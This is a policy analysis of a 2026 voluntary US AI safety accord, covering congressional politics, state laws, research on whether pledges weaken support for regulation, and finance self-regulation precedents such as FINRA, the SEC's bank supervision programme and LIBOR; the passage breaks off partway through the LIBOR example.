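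**Rivalry with China.** Trump described AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place". House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in mid-September that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. In the model, fear of losing the race makes B smaller. If officials thought a law would do 100 units of damage to America's lead, B would fall from 150 to 50, and at p = 0.4 they would accept terms worth 20.

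But the argument is mostly about how strict the rules should be. It has little bearing on whether they should be binding, because an audit takes about as much of a company's time under a pledge as under a statute. A pledge is easier to drop if China catches up, which is an advantage for anyone worried about losing the race, but the possibility of dropping it worries those who want a law.

Johnson also said Congress needed more time to get the policy right. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested bringing the industry together to work out which rules it could impose on itself, perhaps with some form of certification. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety.

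Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to build AI expertise inside government. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. A new board would take time to recruit staff, so the industry would still know more at first. But the government is partly responsible for its shortage of expertise, because it has kept its existing testing center on a small budget and without a permanent director.

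With new incidents coming to light, speed is probably the best argument for a voluntary agreement, but Republican leaders in Congress were arguing for delay. Johnson promised to "further deliberate". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". The accord was itself hasty and closed, so this is a slightly odd reason to prefer it to legislation, although haste matters less in an agreement that companies can leave.

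**Deadlock.** On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that any federal standards also had to deal with differing state laws. He was working on a separate bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

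Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that voluntary programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out stronger ones. Congress in 2026 fits this description fairly well. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that many Democrats also preferred to wait until after the election, when they might get more credit for a law. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, answered "It's June" when asked whether anything could pass that year.

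Deadlock is a poor excuse for the president, however, because he helped cause it. AP reported that Trump was leading the opposition to the executives' calls for oversight and that Johnson had largely deferred to him. A president who wanted a stronger accord could have raised p by threatening to support Warner's bill, and would have given up almost nothing by doing so.

The government may have accepted voluntary terms to gain credit before an election. No official gave this as a reason, so the evidence is circumstantial. The signing came five weeks before the midterms. The National notes that in a Quinnipiac poll published the same day, voters preferred Democrats to win the House by 51% to 39% and said they were more likely to back candidates who put safety ahead of the race to dominate AI. Trump had spent weeks calling fears about AI a hoax.

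Politicians get credit for a pledge on the day they announce it, but its benefits come later and are hard to see. This gives them a reason to care more about how the terms sound than about how well they work. The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. This could be because the government mainly wanted an announcement, or because the accord was drafted in a hurry.

If the accord was meant to win votes, it didn't win enough. Democrats took both chambers, and 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined AI safety with local opposition to data centers, so it doesn't measure how many people were voting about safety.

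Rivalry with China and a dislike of regulation therefore explain the accord better than the bargaining model does. The model is more useful for explaining the members of Congress, including some Republicans, who want a law but doubt that one will pass. On the day of the signing, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called in the Washington Post for mandatory national security tests of AI models before release.

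### Broken promises as consumer deception

In theory, a pledge with penalties for breaking it can work better than a rule for everyone. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a race in which precautions cost money and slow a developer down, but skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When the danger was low, punishing everyone who skipped precautions slowed useful work. Letting developers choose whether to pledge, and punishing only those who broke their pledge, avoided this harm and still made development safer where competition would otherwise have led developers to cut corners. This result depends on punishment, but the accord has no stated penalty, so one would have to come from existing law, most plausibly through a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case for deceiving consumers.

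To win such a case, the FTC has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably, and that it mattered to their decisions. Suppose a developer announces that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when in fact the developer owns the auditor. The claim is plainly misleading, but whether it mattered is less obvious. A bank that gives the developer's software access to its accounts would probably care about the audit, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not.

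A company's first deception case usually ends in a settlement that orders it to change its conduct, and large fines come only if it violates the order. Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement. A deception case can therefore make a voluntary promise binding, but only for one company and only after a breach. The eight years between Facebook's settlement and its fine would also be a long time in AI.

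Deception law gives lawyers a reason to keep a company's commitments few and vague, because a company that promises nothing can't break its word and a precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. A company can also announce that it is withdrawing a promise before it acts differently. Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause, which exposed it to criticism but would be hard to call deceptive.

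The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, and an administration that praised the accord might not want to embarrass its signatories. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their states' consumer protection laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won the attorney general races in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so more attorneys general may soon be willing to bring such cases.

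### California's laws

Legislators can also require practices that companies have already adopted voluntarily. California did this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year before the accord. The act applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

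These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

The signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish frameworks. The California law makes it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the promise misled consumers or affected their purchases. But the company still writes the framework and chooses the thresholds, and it can weaken them if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law will therefore satisfy people who worry that companies don't keep their promises, but not those who object to companies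 deciding how much risk is acceptable. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company with billions in revenue.

California passed another law, on AI auditors, in September 2026. A statute can define who counts as independent and what an auditor must examine, while the federal accord leaves both decisions to the companies.

State laws also change the bargaining over a federal law because they can reduce C, the model's term for what the law would add to a company's costs. A company that already publishes a framework for California pays little more to publish the same one for the whole country. If several states have different rules, a single federal law could even save it money. This may be why OpenAI was urging Congress in June to build on existing state measures, which it called "reverse federalism". Companies' support for regulation is easier to understand if the alternative is more state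 laws.

### Congress after the November elections

The new Congress meets in January 2027. As of December 1, Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, about 31 more votes than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

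Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He repeated the threat at a White House press conference after the election (myportal.gr, *Τραμπ*). He was talking about Democratic bills in general, and AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes agree. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, thinks Trump can still be persuaded because Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

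The veto strongly affects p. Suppose a safety bill has a 90% chance of passing the House and then a 40% chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate. If the president were certain to sign it, p would be 0.36, close to the stronger threat in the example. If the chance that he would sign it or that Congress would override him were only one in four, p would be 0.09, close to the weaker one. These figures are invented, but they show how companies could face a weak threat even if Democrats won both chambers.

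The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in June, probably has the best claim to support from both parties. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote it with him, is now making it stricter and may go ahead without him. A stricter bill would bring more benefit if it became law, but its chances would probably be lower, since losing Obernolte would make Republican votes and Trump's signature less likely. Democrats also disagree among themselves. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from standards written by a federal agency to charters like those for banks.

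Democrats don't need Trump's signature to hold hearings or issue subpoenas. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) warns that companies that have made public safety commitments could face such inquiries. A committee could demand the accord's audit reports, which the companies don't have to publish. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. No law requires the companies to agree, so for now the incoming majority is also relying on voluntary terms.

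## Whether voluntary pledges weaken support for laws

Models of voluntary agreements often assume that people stop campaigning for a law once companies have partly addressed the problem. If so, an industry can use a cheap pledge to avoid an expensive law. A fall in support for binding law caused by voluntary action is called displacement, or "crowding out" in much of the research. Experiments on displacement have mostly used environmental examples, and their results conflict.

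There are three competing predictions about how a voluntary pledge affects public support for a law. It could lower support by making the problem look solved. It could raise support, because a company that promises to fix a problem has admitted that the problem exists and suggested that fixing it is affordable. Or it could have no effect because nobody believes the company. For example, a voter who hears that six AI companies have agreed to outside audits might see less need for a law, want audits required of every developer, or ignore the news.

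### An experiment on six environmental laws

In the most thorough test, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz asked Americans about six possible laws. Five were bans on bluefin tuna sales, genetically modified foods, plastic food packaging, neonicotinoids (insecticides that may kill bees), and wind turbines where birds might be at risk. The sixth would require all new cars to travel at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

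For each law, people read short arguments for and against it and said how much they supported it. They then imagined that companies had voluntarily taken a weaker step, and answered again. They answered a third time after the researchers changed the share of companies taking part.

The voluntary schemes varied in breadth (the share of the industry that joined) and depth (how far companies went beyond existing law and practice). Either all the companies joined or half did. In the shallow version of the tuna scheme, companies stopped fishing in 20% of the waters where bluefin live, and in the deep version they stopped in 40%. The shallow insecticide scheme offered farmers free safety training, and the deep version added a promise not to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees.

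The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, on which support started at 50 among the public and 39 among officials. The public's results below are averages over all the laws. The other rows give the range across the first, second and third law each person considered.

| Group | People | Change if the whole industry joined | Change if half joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of Audubon, a bird conservation group | 2,374 | −13 to −21 | −1 to −3 |
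| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | −10 to −19 | −1 to +1 |
| General public | 1,708 | −10 to −11 | −2 to −3 |
| Government officials | 923 | −7 to −12 | −2 to +1 |

A drop of 10 is a bit more than half a step on the seven-point scale people used to answer, which is a large effect for one hypothetical sentence about companies.

The public reacted about as strongly to shallow schemes as to deep ones. Among activists, meaning people who had joined or signed up to environmental causes, a deep scheme covering the whole industry cut support for the proposed laws by 4 to 8 points more than a shallow one. But even the shallow scheme cut their support by at least 10 points. This matters for the theory that industries behave well when their critics are organised, because voluntary schemes seem able to placate those critics too.

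The question about wind turbines was an exception to the general pattern. This may be because banning turbines would save birds but give up clean energy, so someone who cares about the environment could favour either side.

Malhotra and colleagues tested breadth more closely with a second group of 608 officials, who read about schemes covering 50%, 55%, 75%, 95% or 100% of an industry. Counting only the first scheme each official considered on each issue, support for the law fell by 4, 2, 4, 8 and 14 points. Going from 95% to 100% coverage accounted for almost half of the full effect. This is odd if people are estimating how much harm remains, since 95% of an industry can usually deliver most of the benefit. The officials may be reacting to the unfairness of letting a few companies do nothing, or to the word "all".

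The study asked people the same question repeatedly, which may have prompted them to change their answers. The researchers checked this in 2018 with about 4,000 new participants, some of whom answered only once, and found about the same results.

A more serious problem is that respondents had no reason to doubt the companies. They were asked what the government should do "if all tuna fishing companies take these steps". The experiment therefore measured reactions to promises that companies keep, and could hardly test the prediction that nobody believes them. Respondents in the half-industry version were also told that the remaining companies were doing nothing, which real announcements rarely mention.

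Fewer than one in ten of the officials invited took part, and about three quarters of those in the first sample worked in local government, so the results are a rough guide to how members of Congress would react.

### Evidence against displacement

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found in two studies that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for legislation. The studies covered contested practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, and the effect depended on people's politics. Later researchers describe a moderate rise in support after commitments by individual firms, particularly among conservatives. Conservatives who distrust regulators may be more willing to accept a rule that a large company has already found workable.

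Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) tested real corporate promises on more than 2,800 Americans in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance). In their first experiment, some people read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste before giving their views on a bottle-deposit law. The pledges improved the company's image but had no significant effect on support for the law. They also didn't make Coca-Cola better at persuading people to support or oppose it.

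The second experiment used neonicotinoids, the subject on which Malhotra and colleagues had found the most displacement. People who read about Walmart's efforts to protect bees supported regulation about 3 points more than those who didn't. This small increase seemed to reflect two opposing effects. Readers thought Walmart was less likely to fight the rules, which was associated with more support, but they also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less.

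Kim and colleagues then repeated the whole-industry test and found no significant displacement in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, and the evidence for that drop was marginal.

The earlier finding is much less certain now that a separate team using large samples has found nothing close to a 10-point drop in support. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the original result, because the original team reproduced it in 2018. Americans may have heard so many corporate pledges between the studies that one more makes little difference. A cautious reading is that a pledge by a whole industry can weaken support for a law by anywhere from almost nothing to about 10 points.

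### A Swiss referendum

Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer studied displacement during a real political fight in Switzerland. Campaigners had proposed changing the constitution to impose binding rules on how Swiss companies behave abroad, based on the United Nations' principles on business and human rights (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*). The proposal went to a national referendum.

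*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

Because the law was on a real ballot, respondents had more reason to think about it than people asked about tuna. The result also suggests that a pledge may do little to reduce demand for a law if people doubt the pledge, a possibility the American experiment left out. This fits Kolcava's separate finding that accusations of greenwashing weakened belief in companies' efforts but barely changed support for laws.

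If people become less supportive of a law when they find a voluntary pledge credible, then making a pledge more credible will weaken support for legislation. The September 2026 accord has no penalties and lets companies keep their audits private, so sceptical voters have little reason to drop their demand for a law. If the first audits are public and severe, more people might decide that the accord is enough. Whether that would be bad depends on how well the accord would then work compared with the law it displaced.

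### Why the results differ

The studies covered different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler looked at legislation that would mandate what companies were already doing. The laws in the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues went much further than the voluntary schemes, and most were bans. Someone who supports a ban on genetically modified food mainly because they want something done might settle for labels. Similarly, most of American voters' support for a ban on more powerful AI disappeared when the AI Policy Institute offered them required safeguards instead.

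So a pledge may build support for a law that copies it but weaken support for one that goes much further. The accord could make it easier to pass a bill requiring every developer to hire an external auditor, since supporters could point out that six companies have already agreed to this. It could also make it harder to pass a bill letting a government agency block a model's release, because opponents could describe the audits as a reasonable compromise.

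The number of companies taking part probably matters too. When only one company has acted, people may support a law to make its competitors catch up, but they lose that reason once every company has acted. This would explain why pledges by single firms such as Walmart left support for laws unchanged or slightly raised it, while the only large drops came from hypothetical industry-wide schemes. It doesn't explain why Kim and colleagues found so little displacement when they tested action by a whole industry.

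### Fewer inspections for volunteers

Pledges can also change how strictly officials enforce existing laws. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The targets had no enforcement mechanism. The agency eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. It promised that the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would still face normal inspections.

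Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that members still faced fewer inspections and enforcement actions. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, adjusting for factors including company size, earlier violations and each plant's pollution. By 1995, membership had cut a plant's chance of an inspection by about 26% and its chance of an enforcement action, such as a formal notice of violation, by 44%. A separate version of the analysis found that membership reduced the number of inspections by 37%.

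Companies seem to have anticipated this reward. Those that had recently faced more inspections or an enforcement action were more likely to join, and they had the most to gain from a friendlier regulator.

This may not have harmed the public. Innes and Sam estimate that membership reduced companies' toxic releases by more than 45% of their average level in 1990, mostly in the first year. If members did pollute less, inspectors were right to spend their time elsewhere. But companies chose whether to join, and statistical adjustments can't fully separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Innes and Sam also cite earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether the programme reduced pollution at all.

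The EPA could look up each company's reported releases in a public database. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI developer's models are, so an official who goes easy on signatories would be relying much more on their word. The European Union openly offers similar leniency to developers that sign its Code of Practice, but the Code is tied to a binding law. In the United States, which has little federal AI law to enforce, the more likely harm is that the government never builds the expertise to check companies.

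*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to govern frontier AI, raises the concern that private regulation in general can weaken support for laws. It also argues that private regulation and laws can support each other. The threat of government action can keep private rules strict, and partnerships can pool incident data that no single company would have. Both benefits depend on the government staying interested after companies have volunteered.

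### How much of the industry signed the accord

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta announced that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the accord's controls, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the breadth result carries over to AI, that claim is especially useful politically, but whether it's true depends on which American labs count as major.

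Five of the six signatories develop advanced general-purpose models. The sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips but also releases models. Amazon and Microsoft, which build their own models, didn't sign, and neither did any foreign developer, such as DeepSeek or Mistral.

The table compares several ways of counting with the drops that Malhotra and colleagues measured among officials. The first three rows exclude Nvidia.

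| Companies counted | Signed | Share | Drop in officials' support at the nearest share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five American developers graded in the AI Safety Index | 5 | 100% | 14 points |
| Those five, Amazon and Microsoft | 5 of 7 | 71% | 4 points |
| All nine developers graded in the index | 5 of 9 | 56% | 2 points |
| The 16 companies behind the 2023 White House commitments | 5 of 16 | 31% | Not tested |

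These numbers show how much could depend on how the industry is defined, though they are not a forecast for AI because they come from officials considering tuna, cars, insecticides and packaging. A voter who hears that "the AI companies" have signed will probably assume that nearly all of them did, but may see large gaps in participation if told that Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer stayed out. Supporters of a law would therefore benefit from pointing out who is missing, while companies have an interest in describing the industry narrowly.

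The bottom row understates the accord's coverage of the riskiest systems because several of its 16 companies, which Wang and colleagues scored, mostly build on other developers' models. The top row overstates that coverage if a developer outside the United States could cause the same disaster. Pollution from different factories roughly adds up, so a scheme that covers most of them removes much of the harm, but one careless AI developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe. People who believe this should find partial coverage even less reassuring than the officials did.

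### Testing displacement with AI

Differences in public opinion may also keep the environmental results from carrying over to AI. In the main experiment, public support started in the middle of the scale, whereas large majorities of Americans already favour binding AI rules, and strong opinions are harder to shift. Yet many people know little about AI and seem to form their views as they answer, which could make them easier to sway. Most people polled after the accord still wanted stricter regulation, but those polls had no comparison group. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose among possible regulations, none of which involved a pledge that might make regulation unnecessary.

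A direct test would be fairly simple. A control group would read only a neutral paragraph about advanced AI. Four other groups would read the same paragraph and a description of a pledge to hire external auditors. Two of these groups would read that six named American companies had signed the pledge, and the other two would read that every leading developer in the world had signed it. Within each pair, one group would read that the audits stay private, and the other would read that the auditors had published them and found that the companies kept their promises.

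Everyone would then rate two laws in random order. One would require the same audits of all developers, and the other would let a government agency block a dangerous model. If pledges help laws that copy them and hurt stricter ones, support should rise for the first law and fall for the second. To help distinguish the three predictions, participants would also say whether they think somebody is already dealing with the risks, whether a law looks workable, and whether they believe the companies.

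The sample has to be large enough to catch a small effect. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups,

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect ÷ standard deviation)².

In the Walmart experiment, 3 points was about a seventh of a standard deviation, so detecting an effect of that size takes roughly 780 people per group, or 3,900 across five groups. A 10-point effect would need about 70 per group. The text should leave out Trump, or mention him to a random half of each group, because reactions to the president could easily obscure reactions to the pledge.

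The accord's timetable allows a second test. The six companies are due to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, so a pollster could interview the same people in December and again in January, and compare those who had heard whether the companies met the deadline with those who hadn't. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, since people who follow AI news differ from those who don't, but it would measure reactions to a real pledge by companies that people have reasons to doubt.

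## Self-regulation in finance

A private body polices American stockbrokers, and federal law makes them join it. Two other private or voluntary arrangements in finance had much less law behind them. Between 2004 and 2008, the largest American investment banks accepted government supervision that no statute required. For more than 25 years, a British trade association ran LIBOR, an interest rate used to set payments on contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. The brokers' regulator still operates, but the supervision programme ended in the financial crisis and the trade association lost control of LIBOR after a scandal. Three cases can't prove that the law made the difference, but they give a good idea of what legal backing adds.

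### Brokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that supervises broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Almost any firm that does this business with the American public has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and penalties and can change either. The system is co-regulation, although FINRA calls it self-regulation, because the industry's body does the daily work within limits that the state sets.

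In 2025 FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). It conducted 970 examinations of firms chosen by risk, and more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a particular concern. It also referred 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. FINRA's *Key Statistics* gives the penalties for earlier years:

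| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Repayments to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

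FINRA expelled only 20 firms in six years, but it barred almost 1,300 people. Brokers have much more reason to fear losing the right to work than to fear fines, which are tiny for the industry as a whole. Investment Executive's *U.S. brokers post strong growth* puts the firms' combined revenue for 2025 at $776.8 billion, so they paid about one cent in fines and surrendered profits for every $100 of revenue.

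### The Alpine case

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has spent years arguing that FINRA's power to expel it is unconstitutional. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees, trading without permission and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel found against Alpine in March 2022. It ordered the firm to leave the industry and repay more than $2.3 million, and issued a cease-and-desist order.

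Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court that October. In April 2023, before deciding the appeal, FINRA opened a faster proceeding to expel Alpine. It had concluded that the firm had broken the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions.

Alpine argued in its lawsuit that FINRA operates unconstitutionally whether it is part of the government or private. If it is part of the government, the president should have control over its officers, and the firms it prosecutes should have the same constitutional protections as any other defendant. If it is private, it can't use government power without close government supervision, a principle lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine.

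In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but let FINRA's proceeding continue. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the court thought Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA couldn't expel a member without that review, because a firm might otherwise go out of business before any public official had looked at its case. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further against FINRA.

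On June 2, 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear Alpine's appeal. FINRA filed a rule change the same day to protect its enforcement from such challenges, according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*. Expulsions through the faster procedure now have to wait for SEC review.

The rest of the lawsuit went back to a lower court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that the eighth, about the right to a jury trial, would have to go directly to an appeals court. Howell held that FINRA is private and that its power is lawful because the SEC can rewrite its rules and reverse its penalties. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest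 defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

The original disciplinary case has moved slowly. FINRA's internal appeals body ordered Alpine's expulsion in March 2025 and told the firm to repay about $802,000. ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Orders Firm Expelled After Chief Justice Denies Emergency Claim* (2025) notes, however, that the expulsion depends on the SEC upholding it. The two sides were still exchanging written arguments that December, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Third Motion for Extension of Time* (2025). By then six years had passed since FINRA's complaint, though Alpine had asked for some of the extra time.

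In another challenge, a broker whom FINRA had penalised asked the Supreme Court in October 2026 to consider FINRA's power to impose fines through in-house proceedings, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026).

### Expertise, industry money and the complaints

FINRA defends self-regulation mainly on grounds of expertise. Its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) argues that working closely with firms produces better-informed rules and lets FINRA adapt quickly when markets change. People from member firms sit on its board alongside public representatives, advise on proposed rules and can help judge some disciplinary cases.

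The industry also funds FINRA, which had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, mostly from members' fees, and describes its work as costing taxpayers nothing. Because the fees are compulsory, a firm that dislikes its examiner can't pay a different one instead, as it could with an auditor it had hired. Fines go into a separate account. According to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, the operating budget assumes no fines and staff pay doesn't depend on them, so examiners have no direct financial reason to look for violations.

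Members still have some influence over the money. In 2025 FINRA's board approved $150 million in rebates to firms. FINRA said that it aims to break even over time and that heavy trading had brought in more fees than expected. That's reasonable for a non-profit, but a sceptic could point out that the money might have paid for more examinations.

FINRA's critics disagree about whether it is too strong or too weak. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina. FINRA spent four years investigating and penalising him and his firm, imposing sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC then took four years to decide his appeal, and a second round at both bodies took two more. The Alliance campaigns against the power of government agencies in general, so its hostility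 is expected, but ten years is a very long time for one case. Much of the delay came from the SEC, the public body whose supervision is supposed to make FINRA acceptable.

Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning that SEC review is "symbolic at best", because the agency works from a record that FINRA has compiled. A law review article, *Between Contract and Command*, proposes that the SEC or a court consider the most severe penalties afresh. This would be fairer to the accused, though it would presumably take even longer.

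Small firms have complained for years that FINRA singles them out because they can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). The same article quotes an analysis describing a "significant reining-in" of enforcement in the 2025 figures. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* describes a shift towards fixing problems instead of punishing them, at least in less serious cases. This could be a sensible use of staff, or it could mean that FINRA is yielding to its members. The number of cases doesn't show which, because investors also complain less when the stock market is strong.

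### The investment banks that volunteered

Before 2004 the SEC could regulate the brokerage arms of the big investment banks but had no clear power over their parent companies, where trouble could start and spread. It created the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme to fill this gap. A bank could apply to exempt its brokerage arm from the normal rule on how much capital it had to hold if the parent company accepted supervision of the whole group.

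The arrangement benefited the banks in two ways. They could calculate their brokers' capital with mathematical models and scenario tests instead of fixed ratios, which gave them more favourable treatment. They also satisfied the European Union, which would otherwise have placed significant restrictions on American groups that had no group-wide supervisor at home.

In exchange, a parent company had to open its books to inspectors and report regularly on its finances. It had to keep capital worth at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash to survive a year without new unsecured loans. Seven groups joined. The Federal Reserve already supervised Citigroup and JP Morgan, which left the SEC directly responsible for Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC had about 13 people to monitor these five groups and seven to inspect them.

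In March 2008 lenders lost confidence in Bear Stearns, and within days the bank was close to bankruptcy. JP Morgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. At Senator Charles Grassley's request, the SEC's inspector general investigated the SEC programme that had supervised the bank and published the findings in *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008).

Bear Stearns collapsed even though it had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. Supervisors knew that it held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that its risk management was understaffed and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. They didn't make it correct any of these problems. The programme set no limit on borrowing relative to capital. SEC staff also let the banks' internal auditors do critical work on risk controls that the programme's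 rule reserved for external auditors. The SEC admitted four of five banks, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them.

The inspector general released the findings on September 26, 2008, as the programme was ending. The same day, SEC chairman Christopher Cox declared that "voluntary regulation does not work" in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008). He argued that supervisors had less authority because the banks could leave whenever they liked, and he blamed the main failures on the lack of a law giving any agency power over the parent companies. Almost no banks were left to supervise by then, because Lehman had announced its bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

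Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A bank that left the programme would have lost its capital exemption and put its European business at risk, so the SEC had some bargaining power, and the inspector general found that it had missed chances to push Bear Stearns harder. The SEC also admitted banks to the programme before inspecting them, though no gap in the law forced it to. Compulsory supervision didn't save other lenders either. In remarks to the Senate published by the SEC, Cox said that the programme's capital and liquidity measures came from commercial banking, where the results were similarly bad. The inspector general did not claim that weak supervision caused the collapse. The voluntary design probably made supervisors more timid, but they were also enforcing standards that didn't measure the real danger.

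### LIBOR

The British Bankers' Association, the banks' own trade body, ran the process for setting the London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) from 1986. Each morning, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m., without having to borrow anything. With a panel of 16, the calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. LIBOR helped to set payments on mortgages, company loans and derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate.

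Banks that answered the question also traded derivatives tied to LIBOR, so a tiny change in the rate could make them money. Dropping the extreme answers limited the cheating but couldn't prevent it. Suppose a bank's honest answer is 2.48%, which falls among the middle eight. It submits a figure below everyone else's instead. The calculation drops this false answer, but the fourth-lowest honest one, say 2.40%, now counts in its place. The average falls by

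(2.48 − 2.40) ÷ 8 = 0.01 percentage points.

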